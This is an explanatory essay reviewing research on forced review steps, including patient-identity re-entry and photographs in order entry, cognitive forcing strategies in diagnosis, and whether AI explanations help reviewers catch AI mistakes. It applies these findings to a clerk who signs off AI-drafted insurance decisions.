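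Re-entry could be more useful to the clerk than to the doctor, because the search supplies a fact that the clerk did not have, but it would also take longer. The trial provides no evidence about errors of judgement. Spector and colleagues distinguish execution errors, in which someone carries out a sound plan wrongly, such as ordering Mr Allen's antibiotic in Mrs Brown's record, from planning errors, in which the plan itself is wrong. A clerk who decides that a flood exclusion covers a burst pipe makes a planning error, and could type in every date and name correctly without questioning that decision.

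If the open record's heading stays visible, an inattentive doctor who has the wrong patient's record open can copy the initials from it, and the software will accept them. A clerk asked for a lapse date can likewise copy it from the AI's draft if it already appears there. Copying may account for some of the errors that re-entry failed to stop.

### How much of the benefit comes from the pause?

Typing takes longer than clicking, so the benefit of re-entry might come partly from the delay. Green, Hripcsak and colleagues (2015), in *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System*, tested a delay without typing in five New York emergency departments. At the start of each ordering session, doctors saw a prompt to confirm the patient's identity, which they could not dismiss for 2.5 seconds.

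Wrong-patient orders fell by 30%, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 according to a summary by NEJM Journal Watch. The reduction held up against a comparison group of patients on the hospitals' wards. A click with an enforced pause did better than Adelman's plain click and somewhat worse than re-entry. The comparison is loose, because Green's study was not randomised and emergency departments start with more of these errors. Still, it suggests that much of re-entry's effect comes from the pause. Researchers would have to compare typing with an equally long wait to separate the effect of typing from that of the pause.

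Green and colleagues also followed the departments for longer than most studies of this kind. After two years, the rate of wrong-patient orders was still 24.8% lower than before the change. Other changes in that time could have contributed, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that doctors soon learn to ignore any repeated prompt. The viewing times are also evidence against that idea. Doctors kept the box open for 4.2 seconds on average, well beyond the minimum, and for 4.9 seconds when they went on to report that they had the wrong patient.

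The box added about 2.1 minutes to a shift, and preventing one wrong-patient event took 1.5 hours of doctors' time. The time needed depends heavily on how common errors are. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reports that re-entry added 6.6 seconds per session in Adelman's trial. If 58 of every 100,000 orders were errors and every order triggered a prompt, clinicians would spend about 183 hours typing per 100,000 orders to prevent 23 errors, or roughly eight hours per error. The true figure is lower, since one session can cover several orders. Even eight hours is far less than the roughly 124 hours of nursing time that double checking might take to prevent one error.

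Doctors in Green's study also backed out of about five in every 1,000 sessions because they had selected the wrong patient, whereas wrong-patient events fell by only 0.6 per 1,000 orders. Sessions and orders are different units, but the gap is wide. Many of these doctors would presumably have noticed the mistake before finishing the order anyway. Some might never have noticed it, in which case the retract-and-reorder count understates the benefit. An organisation that counts every cancelled approval as an error prevented will probably overstate what its review step achieves.

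### A small project with a hard stop

St. Barnabas Hospital in the Bronx went further and used a hard stop, a block that the user cannot override. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* describes a prompt that required clinicians to type the patient's initials and year of birth before ordering. If the entry was wrong, the clinician got a second try, in case of a typing mistake. After a second wrong entry, the software blocked the order.

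Wrong-patient events in the emergency department fell 35%, from 6.125 to 4 a week, over the eight weeks after the launch. The drop is similar to Adelman's, but it is weak evidence by itself, and the project had no control group. If both averages cover eight weeks, they represent 49 and 32 events, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the second to the first is about 0.42 to 1.02, which just includes no change.

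The hospital also reported that the department's share of the hospital's wrong-patient events fell from 37% to 19%. The department's improvement can explain only part of that fall, because the figures imply that events elsewhere rose from roughly 10 a week to 17. Counts of rare events can change that much for reasons unrelated to a new prompt.

The staff's comments to the project team are more informative. Doctors said the prompt made them realise they had the wrong patient before they typed anything. If so, the interruption mattered more than the software's check of the typed initials against the record. The prompt added 6.2 seconds to a session at first, but only 4.0 seconds for clinicians who knew the system well. They may have become faster at typing or been giving the question less thought.

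Testing also showed that the prompt failed to appear for some clinicians and appeared throughout the hospital when the team had meant it only for the emergency department. A more worrying fault stopped clinicians who had entered the wrong details from ordering anything for that patient for the rest of the visit. The team fixed this quickly, but a hard stop that misfires can keep a doctor from giving a patient an urgent drug, a risk that clicking to confirm does not carry. The equivalent for the insurer would be a valid claim that nobody can approve because the policy schedule is missing from the file.

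### Reasons that colleagues can read

Software can check initials because they are either right or wrong. A rule can also require the reviewer to give a written reason, which software cannot easily check. The best-known medical example of requiring a reason concerns antibiotics for colds, bronchitis and other infections usually caused by viruses, which antibiotics do not treat.

*Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment* (Persell, Friedberg and colleagues, 2013) describes the design of a trial of "accountable justification". When a clinician prescribed an antibiotic for one of these infections, an alert summarised the guideline against it and asked for a reason in the clinician's own words, with no ready-made answers. The reason went into the patient's medical record, where other clinicians could see it. A clinician could leave the box empty and still prescribe,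 but the record would read "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given." Cancelling the prescription required no explanation.

A pilot in one Chicago practice, with 27 doctors and one nurse practitioner, found no benefit from accountable justification. Wang and Groene (2020), in *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, give an odds ratio of 0.98, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.42 to 2.29. The interval runs from cutting the odds by more than half to more than doubling them, so the pilot could not show whether justification helps. Monthly emails comparing clinicians with their best-performing colleagues looked more promising, with an odds ratio of 0.45, but that interval also included no effect (0.18 to 1.11).

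The larger trial, reported by Meeker and colleagues in 2016, enrolled 269 clinicians at 49 clinics and ran for 18 months. It assigned whole practices to the interventions and required each clinic to have its own building so that clinicians in different groups would have little contact. Compared with practices that did not use it, accountable justification reduced inappropriate antibiotic prescribing by 7.0 percentage points, or about seven prescriptions for every 100 patients with these infections. This trial deserves far more weight than the pilot because of its size.

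Persell and colleagues expected the requirement to work because the alert reminded clinicians that their profession disapproves of such prescriptions, made prescribing slightly more trouble than not prescribing, and exposed the decision to colleagues' judgement. A private text box would still add the trouble, but colleagues would not see the answer. A doctor who expects nobody to read it can type "needs it" and move on, whereas one whose partner will see the same patient next week has to imagine the partner reading it.

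However, the trial could not show how much the audience mattered. Every clinician who had to give a reason also saw the guideline and knew that colleagues could read the reason. An insurer that required reasons without showing them to colleagues would be relying on a version the trial did not test.

A clinician could also avoid the alert, and keep the prescription from counting against the study's measure of success, by recording a cold as sinusitis. The alert depended on the diagnosis the clinician entered, and sinusitis was not among those for which antibiotics counted as inappropriate. The researchers planned to look at antibiotic prescribing more broadly as a secondary outcome, which would help reveal such relabelling.

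For AI sign-off, a lot depends on which decision requires a reason. The antibiotic alert made clinicians justify the option that was usually wrong. Many approval screens would do the reverse if they asked for a reason only when the reviewer overrides the AI. The clerk could then approve a bad draft with one click but would have to write a paragraph to send it back. This would discourage necessary refusals as well as unnecessary ones. In signal detection terms, it raises the criterion, $c$, without making the clerk better at telling good drafts from bad ones. Asking for a reason only on approval would lower the criterion, and the clerk would send more good drafts back. Asking for a reason for both decisions removes the bias, but the clerk then has to write something about all 1,000 drafts.

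### Are mandatory fields filled in accurately?

The indication field, where a clinician states the diagnosis that a drug is meant to treat, falls between typing initials and composing a reason. *Preventing Wrong-Drug and Wrong-Patient Errors with Indication Alerts in CPOE Systems* (Lambert, 2022) reports on such prompts at two American health systems. They appeared when a clinician chose certain drugs for a patient whose list of medical problems contained no matching diagnosis. At NewYork-Presbyterian, the clinician had to fill in the field to complete the order, but could do so by picking from a list of suitable diagnoses or clicking "not applicable". At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, an alert interrupted the order instead.

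Clinicians who reviewed patients' charts judged the added diagnoses accurate 88% of the time in New York and 90% in Chicago, so people evidently do not fill in required fields at random. But accuracy is a poor guide to attention here, because the list offered only diagnoses that fitted the drug, and most doctors had chosen the drug for a good reason. A doctor who picked the most common diagnosis without thinking would often have been right.

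The prompts also increased the number of mistaken entries. For every 100,000 relevant orders, clinicians added about 65,000 diagnoses, up from about 20,000. At an error rate of 10% to 12%, the extra 45,000 would include about 5,000 wrong ones. These stay in patients' records, where other doctors may rely on them. A review that makes the clerk record a cause for every claim could similarly fill the insurer's files with guesses that later look like verified facts.

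The evidence that the prompts reduced errors is mixed. Galanter, Falck and Burns (2013), in *Indication-based prescribing prevents wrong-patient medication errors*, found that an earlier alert of this type intercepted some orders for the wrong patient. Such an alert can catch these errors because a doctor who orders insulin and learns that the patient has no diagnosis of diabetes has a reason to check the name. In Lambert's study, though, the rate at which clinicians placed and then retracted wrong-patient orders did not change, while the rate at which they started an order, abandoned it, and placed it for someone else rose from 156 to 276 per 100,000.

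Lambert counts each of these abandoned orders as an error that the clinician caught, and therefore as an improvement in safety. That may be right, but the researchers had expected retractions to fall as clinicians caught mistakes earlier, and retractions did not fall. The prompts may have exposed errors that nobody would otherwise have noticed. Or some doctors may have given up on an order because of the extra field and then ordered the same common drug for their next patient, which a computer would count the same way. The study can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because it compared periods before and after the prompts without a control group and was disrupted by the COVID-19 pandemic.

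It is still worth copying the indication prompt's selectivity. The prompt appeared only when the drug did not match the record, which happened in about 13% of completed orders, and prompting at every order would have taken much more of the clinicians' time. An insurer could likewise require re-entry only when the software finds a conflict between the draft and the file, although this would not help with errors the software cannot detect.

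### Restrictions that people get around

A restriction may not work even if it is based on a reasonable theory of why people make mistakes. Most wrong-patient orders follow interruptions, so stopping doctors from having several records open at once seemed sensible. *Patient Identification* (2016), a guide to hospital record systems from ONC, the US government's health technology office, recommended a limit of one open record.

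Researchers then tested the limit on open records in a randomised trial of 3,356 clinicians who placed 12.1 million orders. Those restricted to one open record made wrong-patient errors no less often than those allowed four. The trial was a weaker test than its size suggests, because clinicians allowed four still placed most of their orders with only one open. But several non-randomised studies also found no benefit.

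The limit also led clinicians to get around it by using a colleague's log-in or giving orders aloud, according to *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026). Both workarounds are risky for patients, and borrowing a log-in also defeats the purpose of a sign-off, because the record names someone who did not make the decision.

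Barcodes have a similar weakness. In many hospitals, nurses scan a barcode on the patient's wristband before giving a drug or taking blood. Scanning helps overall. In one analysis that Weatherford and colleagues cite, blood from one patient ended up in a tube labelled for another less than a third as often in places that used electronic identification as in places that relied on manual checks. But staff can scan a copy of the wristband somewhere else, and the software will accept it even though no one has confirmed who is in the bed. A palm scan is harder to get around because it needs the patient's hand.

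### Photographs and the current American guidance

Some hospitals appear to have reduced wrong-patient orders by displaying a photograph of the patient at the top of the record, which requires no extra work from clinicians. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* covers 2,558,746 orders for 71,851 patients. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of a wrong-patient order were 0.57 times as high when a photograph was displayed (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.61). In a children's hospital system, Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found odds 40% lower. These reductions match what re-entry achieved.

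Neither study assigned photographs at random. Patients with a photograph on file may differ from those without one, for instance because staff had time to register them properly, and statistical adjustment may not remove every such difference. However, the retract-and-reorder measure misses errors that nobody reverses, which probably biases the results against photographs. A photograph stays on the screen after the doctor has placed the order, which should make a mistake easier to notice and reverse. That would raise the number of recorded events, so the studies may understate the benefit of photographs.

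Displayed evidence seems to work here because people can recognise a face in a photograph, or notice that it is the wrong one, without effort. When a policy schedule is shown beside an AI's draft, the clerk has to find the lapse date and compare it with another date, and nothing on the page looks wrong at a glance. An insurer could make a mismatch easier to notice by putting the two dates side by side in large type, but only if the software could already identify which fact to show.

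American guidance has moved away from re-entry and towards photographs. The 2016 guide gave typing the patient's initials before signing an order as an example of a potentially useful practice, and Columbia University's page still describes the guide as recommending this. The current edition, ONC's *Patient Identification* (2025), drops the limit on open records and makes photographs a separate recommended practice, with the evidence graded "strong". Re-entry appears only in the implementation notes for other recommendations. One note suggests it as a fallback for hospitals whose software does not support photographs or that have no photographs available.

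The other note is about newborns. ONC advises photographing patients older than three months, so younger babies have no photo. Newborn units also have twins and triplets with nearly identical names. ONC recommends that these units use re-entry, more distinctive names, or both.

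## Do cognitive forcing strategies reduce diagnostic error?

Typing in a fact from the record may do nothing to prevent an error of judgement, such as deciding that a flood exclusion covers a burst pipe. To prevent such errors, medical educators have tried to make doctors stop and reconsider before they settle on a diagnosis.

Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician in Canada, set out the approach in *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003). Croskerry argued that thinking errors underlie most wrong diagnoses in emergency departments and that doctors could prevent many of them through metacognition, or watching their own thinking. A doctor who knows where people tend to go wrong can learn to stop and question a first impression at those points.

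Cognitive forcing strategies rest on dual-process theory, which Croskerry and Nimmo (2011) later explained for practising doctors. A fast, automatic process lets a doctor recognise shingles at a glance, but the doctor needs a slow, deliberate one to weigh conflicting test results. The fast process is usually right. Gruppen and colleagues found in 1988 that primary care doctors had the correct diagnosis in 78% of cases from the patient's main complaint alone. In Croskerry's view, errors mostly arise when the fast process produces a wrong answer and the doctor doesn't use the slow one to check it.

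In engineering, a forcing function is a feature that makes a mistake physically difficult, such as the switch that stops a microwave oven when the door opens. A cognitive forcing function interrupts a quick judgement and makes the person think deliberately before deciding. Croskerry's strategies mostly rely on doctors to interrupt themselves, whereas forced provenance review would build the interruption into the software.

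### One patient, several ways to pause

Suppose an ambulance brings in a 60-year-old man on a Friday night. He is confused, slurs his words and smells of beer, and the doctor decides within seconds that he is drunk and can sleep it off. But he fell on the way home and is bleeding inside his skull. Two hours later he is drowsier, his notes list a blood thinner, and a nurse has recorded a graze behind his ear. UMEM Educational Pearls, a teaching site for emergency doctors, describes mistaking bleeding inside the skull for drunkenness as a classic trap.

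In a diagnostic time-out, the doctor pauses before acting and asks whether the diagnosis is right. It may well still seem right, because pausing doesn't prompt the doctor to consider the graze or the blood thinner.

The doctor could instead ask "what else could this be?" The Rheumatologist's *Debiasing Strategies* gives two more specific versions of the question: what is the second most likely diagnosis, and which diagnosis must the doctor not miss? The doctor might answer "low blood sugar" to the first and "a head injury" to the second. The possible head injury is a good reason to feel the man's scalp, but the doctor could also decide that it is unlikely and not check.

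Checklists come in two types. A process checklist covers the doctor's thinking and includes items such as whether the doctor has considered the flaws of intuition. A content checklist covers the patient. For a confused patient, it might list blood sugar, pupils, scalp and blood thinners, and a doctor who follows it will find the graze on the scalp.

Structured reflection, also called deliberate reflection, takes the most work. In *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, the doctor gives an initial diagnosis, then lists the findings that support it, those that count against it, and those that should be present if it were correct but aren't. The doctor then does the same for alternative diagnoses. Here the smell of beer and the slurred speech support drunkenness. The growing drowsiness counts against it, because the alcohol should be wearing off. A drunk man should also have a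 high breath alcohol reading, but this man's was low. The graze, the blood thinner and the drowsiness all support a head injury, so the doctor will probably order a scan.

### Teaching students to catch themselves

Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues, in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (2014), tested whether doctors can learn to use these strategies on their own. They gave 145 final-year medical students in Canada a 90-minute seminar on two traps. The first is to stop searching after finding one diagnosis when the patient has two. The second is to choose a common diagnosis because it comes easily to mind when the right one is rarer. The students learned to watch for both traps and practised on sample cases. Another 46 students spent the time on private study.

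More than three weeks later, all the students took an exam with six test cases hidden among its 48 questions. Two cases had a second diagnosis to find, two had only one diagnosis but tempted students to add another, and two had an uncommon diagnosis that resembled a common one.

| | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for a second diagnosis when there was one | 52% | 48% |
| Found it, among those who looked | 54% | 48% |
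| Named a second diagnosis when there was none | 64% | 77% |
| Found the uncommon diagnosis | 45% | 45% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The third row is the closest measure in these trials to a false-refusal rate, and it is high in both groups. Students named a second diagnosis at least as often when there was none as when there was one, so they were willing to keep searching but couldn't tell when there was something to find. In one case, a heart tracing showed both a heart attack and an irregular rhythm called atrial fibrillation, and looking at the tracing for longer wouldn't help a student who can't recognise atrial fibrillation.

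The trial could have missed a modest benefit. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 20 percentage points, and a much lower chance of detecting one of 10 points. The researchers trained the first eight groups to come through the department and used the next three for comparison, rather than assigning students at random. Students might have forgotten a single seminar after three weeks, although an earlier pilot by the same team also found no effect immediately after the teaching. A more important limit for the question of sign-off is that the exam did not require the trained students to use what they had learned.

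### A checklist that nobody could skip

O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, randomly assigned doctors and medical students to solve ten short online cases with or without a checklist called SLOW. Each case was designed to trigger a particular bias. The letters stood for four prompts: whether the participant was sure, what was lacking or needed another look, whether the opposite could be true, and what the worst case would be. The SLOW group had to complete the checklist on screen after each case before moving on to the next.

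Participants who used the checklist got an average of 2.8 out of ten cases right, compared with 3.1 for those without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.94 fewer correct answers to 0.45 more. The researchers had planned for a gain of 10%, or one extra case in ten. The interval excludes a gain that large, even though the trial analysed only 76 people instead of the intended 168. About three quarters of those who started had given up or rushed through with one-word or nonsense answers. The people who finished were probably more patient than most, which should have favoured the checklist.

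The SLOW group took 1,472 seconds on average and the others 1,359, a difference of about 11 seconds per case that could have been due to chance. In that time, doctors were meant to answer four questions that would make them rethink their diagnosis. O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether participants "simply rapidly clicked through the options", which would mean the checklist had become a click confirmation.

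Interviews gave a much better impression of the tool. The researchers asked another 20 students and doctors, most of them using SLOW, to think aloud as they worked on the cases. Participants liked the tool. It helped many of them start again and look at the problem differently, and some who still had the wrong diagnosis made safer plans for the patient. But someone explaining their thoughts to a researcher can't click through a checklist unnoticed, and O'Sullivan and Schofield acknowledge that speaking a thought aloud may itself make it more deliberate. An organisation could be misled in the same way if it pilots a forced review by sitting beside a few reviewers and asking their opinion.

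### Checklists about the patient

Checklists with medical content have done better than checklists about thinking, though not always. *Content-Specific Checklists*, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's summary of trials, reports that in one trial, heart specialists in training averaged 0.39 errors in reading heart tracings with a checklist and 1.04 without. In another, medical students detected 50.1% of abnormalities on chest X-rays with a checklist and 41.9% without.

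Shimizu and colleagues (2013) compared a checklist of possible diagnoses with a general checklist about bias. Medical students who used the list of diagnoses did significantly better than those who relied on intuition, especially on difficult cases, but the bias checklist made no significant difference. Sibbald and colleagues (2019) ran a similar comparison for heart tracings and found that neither type of checklist helped.

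An earlier trial by Sibbald's group suggests that a checklist might work by prompting doctors to gather more information. Doctors in training diagnosed heart conditions by examination, and their accuracy rose from 46% to 51% with a checklist. The checklist helped only those who could get more information while using it, and those who had to rely on what they remembered gained nothing. In the example above, the checklist item "scalp" would be of little use to a doctor who could no longer examine the patient.

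All of these experiments used prepared material. Ely and Graber (2015) tested a checklist of possible diagnoses with primary care doctors in clinical practice and found no significant difference from ordinary care. This doesn't rule out a benefit. Most patients in primary care have straightforward problems, and the students in Shimizu's study gained most on difficult ones, so a checklist that helps with a few hard cases may have little measurable effect across a normal day's patients.

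### Going back over the findings

Silvia Mamede, Henk Schmidt and colleagues developed structured reflection and have tested it more than anyone else. In their 2010 experiment, internal medicine residents evaluated some cases and then diagnosed new ones, a few of which resembled the earlier cases but had a different cause. When working quickly, the residents tended to give the earlier diagnosis. Their accuracy improved when they returned to the cases and went through the findings for and against each possible diagnosis, even though they had the same medical knowledge and case descriptions as before.

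Similar experiments have found gains in general practice, according to *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* (Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues, 2019). Two reviews of the field also ranked structured reflection among the most consistently successful methods. Kathryn Lambe, who led one of those reviews, then tested it on a larger group, 186 medical students. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018), the students diagnosed fictional cases from first impressions or with a short or long version of guided reflection. Neither version improved their accuracy.

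The students' limited knowledge may explain the difference. In another of Mamede's experiments, careful analysis helped doctors in training only with complex cases and medical students only with simple ones. The doctors could already solve the simple cases at a glance, and the students didn't know enough to solve the complex ones however long they thought. Careful analysis seems to help most when people know enough to solve a case but wouldn't do so at first glance.

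Pooled results show a small benefit. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022) combined 29 controlled studies with 2,732 participants, covering checklists, reflection and other aids that a doctor could use at work. The estimated improvement was 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29), excluding three studies in which participants had first trained with the tool. An average doctor with such a tool would do better than about 58% of doctors without one.

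The analysis found no significant differences between subgroups, but these contained only a few small studies, so it can't settle whether tools that send doctors back to the evidence work better than those that only tell them to think. The head-to-head trial by Shimizu's group and the result on access to information still favour going back to the evidence, but each is a single experiment. The pooled results also don't show what happens on a ward. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* points out that researchers have studied doctors' thinking mainly in experiments and simulations.

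### Haste or missing knowledge?

Croskerry's followers and critics disagree about why doctors get diagnoses wrong. Ginsburg (2025) takes the followers' view in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, a lecture for new emergency doctors, which attributes mistakes mostly to how doctors think and much less to what they don't know. On this view, the doctor who sent the man with the head injury to sleep it off knew that blood thinners make bleeding dangerous, and needed only to stop and think.

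Geoffrey Norman, a co-author of Sherbino's trial, and several colleagues have argued for the other position. They accept that fast thinking can go wrong, but point out that slow thinking can too, since people can hold only a few things in mind at once. They attribute many errors to gaps in knowledge, which pausing cannot fix. They would reduce errors by teaching doctors more medicine, or by helping them find and use what they already know.

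Slower diagnoses are mostly no more accurate than faster ones, which suggests that haste is not the main problem. Sherbino and colleagues found in 2012 that correct diagnoses took less time than wrong ones, but this is weak evidence because hard cases both take longer and produce more errors. Better evidence comes from three experiments in which researchers told some participants to be careful and thorough and others to go as fast as they could. They found no difference in accuracy. In another experiment, severe time pressure did increase errors among novices, but the researchers kept telling participants that they were falling behind, which may have made them anxious as well as hurried.

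Reviews of real diagnostic errors may overstate the role of haste, because reviewers who know that a diagnosis was wrong tend to find bias in the thinking behind it. Graber and colleagues (2005) studied 100 diagnostic errors and linked about 68% of them to a cognitive bias, most often stopping the search too early. Zwaan and colleagues (2016) asked experts on diagnostic error to read descriptions of how doctors had reached a diagnosis. The experts found twice as many biases when they learned that the diagnosis had turned out to be wrong, even though the doctor's reasoning was identical. They also barely agreed on which biases were present. An auditor who reviews a clerk's bad approval could likewise see carelessness in work that would have looked fine if the draft had been correct.

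Mamede's 2010 experiment is the best evidence that missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation for diagnostic error, because the same doctors gave better answers to the same cases without learning anything new. Norman's side replies that structured reflection makes doctors retrieve medical knowledge and compare it with the findings, which is very different from telling them to slow down. That seems right, but it concedes much of Croskerry's point. A doctor can know that blood thinners are dangerous but fail to think of it until a procedure brings it to mind. Both sides could accept that such a procedure helps, but they would still disagree about how often doctors make errors because they don't use knowledge they have.

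A general instruction to reflect leaves the doctor to decide what to reconsider, and the doctor has no particular reason to doubt the findings that matter. Monteiro and colleagues (2015) let doctors in training choose which of their diagnoses to revisit. The doctors had some sense of where they had gone wrong, since they had spent longer on those cases and were more likely to revisit them. But they changed their diagnosis in only 8% of the cases they had got wrong. Structured reflection gives the doctor a more specific task. For example, a doctor who has to write down the findings against a diagnosis of drunkenness must go back to the notes and look for some.

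Specific information about a case can also help. Mamede and colleagues found that telling participants that medical faculty had found certain cases difficult was enough to make their diagnoses more accurate. People can use such a warning to decide where extra effort is worthwhile, which they can't do with a tick box that appears on all 1,000 of the insurer's drafts.

The type of bias may also determine which remedy works. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* separates anchoring (sticking too closely to a first impression) from confirmation bias (giving more weight to evidence that supports an existing belief). The article suggests that a delay, or having to consider several possibilities at the start, may be enough to reduce anchoring. Reducing confirmation bias often takes more work, such as a deliberate search for evidence against the favoured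 diagnosis. A clerk who reads the AI's draft before reading the claim file is vulnerable to both biases.

Forced provenance review can give a clerk missing facts, which a pause can't. For example, a clerk who opens the policy schedule will see the lapse date. But a clerk who doesn't know how insurance law distinguishes a flood from a burst pipe won't learn it from the claim file, and is in the same position as the student who couldn't recognise atrial fibrillation. An organisation would do better to send that claim to someone with the right expertise than to make the same clerk look at it for longer.

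### Doctors trained to question AI

Many organisations rely on training to keep people alert to AI's mistakes, much as Croskerry hoped to teach doctors to notice their own. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a trial in Pakistan that tested how well trained doctors cope with bad AI advice. The trial recruited 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour AI course covering what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

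Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ordinary medical resources and recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers randomly assigned half the doctors to see ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, they inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants chose to use the recommendations, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician. Three doctors who did not know which group each participant was in scored the answers, giving credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

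| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages understate the effect of a bad recommendation, because half of the second group's cases came with good ones. If the second group did as well as the first on the three unaltered cases, its doctors chose the right diagnosis on the three altered ones only about 62% of the time. The researchers planted the errors, so newer, more accurate models would not change this result, though they would make such errors rarer in practice.

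However, the gap reflects both the harm from bad advice and the loss of good advice. The first group had sound recommendations for all six cases, and some of those doctors would have got some cases wrong without them. A doctor in the second group who ignored ChatGPT completely would have lacked this help and might also have scored lower than the first group. A third group without any AI would have shown how much each effect contributed.

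The trial also can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained doctors might have done even worse. It does show that doctors can complete 20 hours of training, including practice in judging AI output, and still do much worse when the advice is flawed. The course could teach them that a language model makes plausible mistakes, but not which three of their six cases contained one. They had the case descriptions throughout and could compare each recommendation with the patient's findings, but the procedure didn't require them to.

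## Does showing an AI's reasoning help people catch its mistakes?

The trained doctors in Pakistan had no reliable way to tell which of ChatGPT's recommendations contained errors. Showing reviewers how the AI reached its answer might help if bad answers come with visibly bad reasons. Forced provenance review partly relies on this assumption.

The insurance clerk's screen could show the AI's reasons in several forms. The software might highlight the words in the claim file that most influenced the decision, such as "lapsed" and "1 March". It might give a written rationale, which is a short argument for the decision, such as "The policy lapsed eight days before the loss." Or it might show a reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that many language models write before they answer. For the burst pipe, the trace would list the dates of the leak and the lapse, compare them, and end with the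 conclusion that the insurer owes nothing. By contrast, a model can write a rationale after giving its decision, in order to justify it.

### Explanations that made people agree

By 2020, many experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these experiments was usually much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it would have improved their results. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time.

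Bansal's team therefore chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school entrance exam. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions right. Workers with AI help saw its answer and confidence level, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was a set of highlighted phrases. For the logic questions, the researchers prepared arguments of one or two sentences themselves, because they found no software that could write reasonable ones.

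The AI's answers made workers more accurate, but adding explanations did not help further. On beer reviews, workers were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights supporting that answer. The highlights made workers more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out in the average. The written arguments for the logic questions had the same two effects. A reviewer affected this way rejects fewer good items but also catches fewer bad ones. In signal detection terms, the explanation raises the criterion, $c$, without improving sensitivity, $d'$.

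The exception was book reviews, where highlights made workers about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews without help, and the software told workers after each review whether they had been right, so they may have learned to distrust the AI. The insurer's clerk would seldom get such feedback.

Bansal and colleagues also tried showing workers an argument for a second answer whenever the AI's confidence in its first answer was low. Workers then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. The second argument could make them doubt the AI's answer, but they still had to work out the right one.

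Experts have not clearly done better with highlights. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose the cause of breathing failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. A sound AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when a heat map showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced it. The researchers also built biased models, including one that favoured pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Biased advice lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without a heat map and 9.1 points with one, a difference that could be due to chance. A heat map can show that the lower left lung influenced the model, but the clinician must still decide whether that area shows pneumonia.

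*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a similar result with 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when the software also highlighted parts of the scan. The last increase was not statistically significant.

### The cost of checking a maze

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed one possible explanation for these results in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argued that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, rather than automatically deferring to an AI that explains itself, and that the explanations in earlier experiments had not made checking any easier. For example, an AI might explain its estimate of the calories in a photographed meal by listing the calories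 in each ingredient, but checking that list takes about as much effort as estimating the total yourself.

To test this, they used mazes with four possible exits, only one of which could be reached from the start. An AI suggested an exit, and in some conditions it also drew its route on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the drawn route went through a wall. The argument then runs as follows:

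1. Accepting the AI's suggestion takes no effort, and in these experiments it was right 80% of the time.
2. Solving the maze takes little effort if the maze is small and a great deal if it is large.
3. Following the drawn route takes much less effort than searching a large maze for the way out. A person who sees the line cross a wall knows that the route is invalid.
4. In a small maze, the drawn route therefore saves almost no work. In a large one, it offers an affordable check to people who would otherwise have accepted the suggestion blindly.

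The results mostly fitted this account. In an experiment with 340 people, the drawn route made no clear difference to overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but it reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50. The researchers had expected it to help in the 25 by 25 mazes too.

The form of the explanation also mattered. When the AI gave its route in words ("left, up, right, up"), people accepted its wrong suggestions about as often as when they saw no route. The words contained the same information as the line, but the reader had to match each one to a square in the maze. Most explanations a language model gives a reviewer are prose, and a clerk who reads a paragraph about an exclusion must similarly connect it to the policy.

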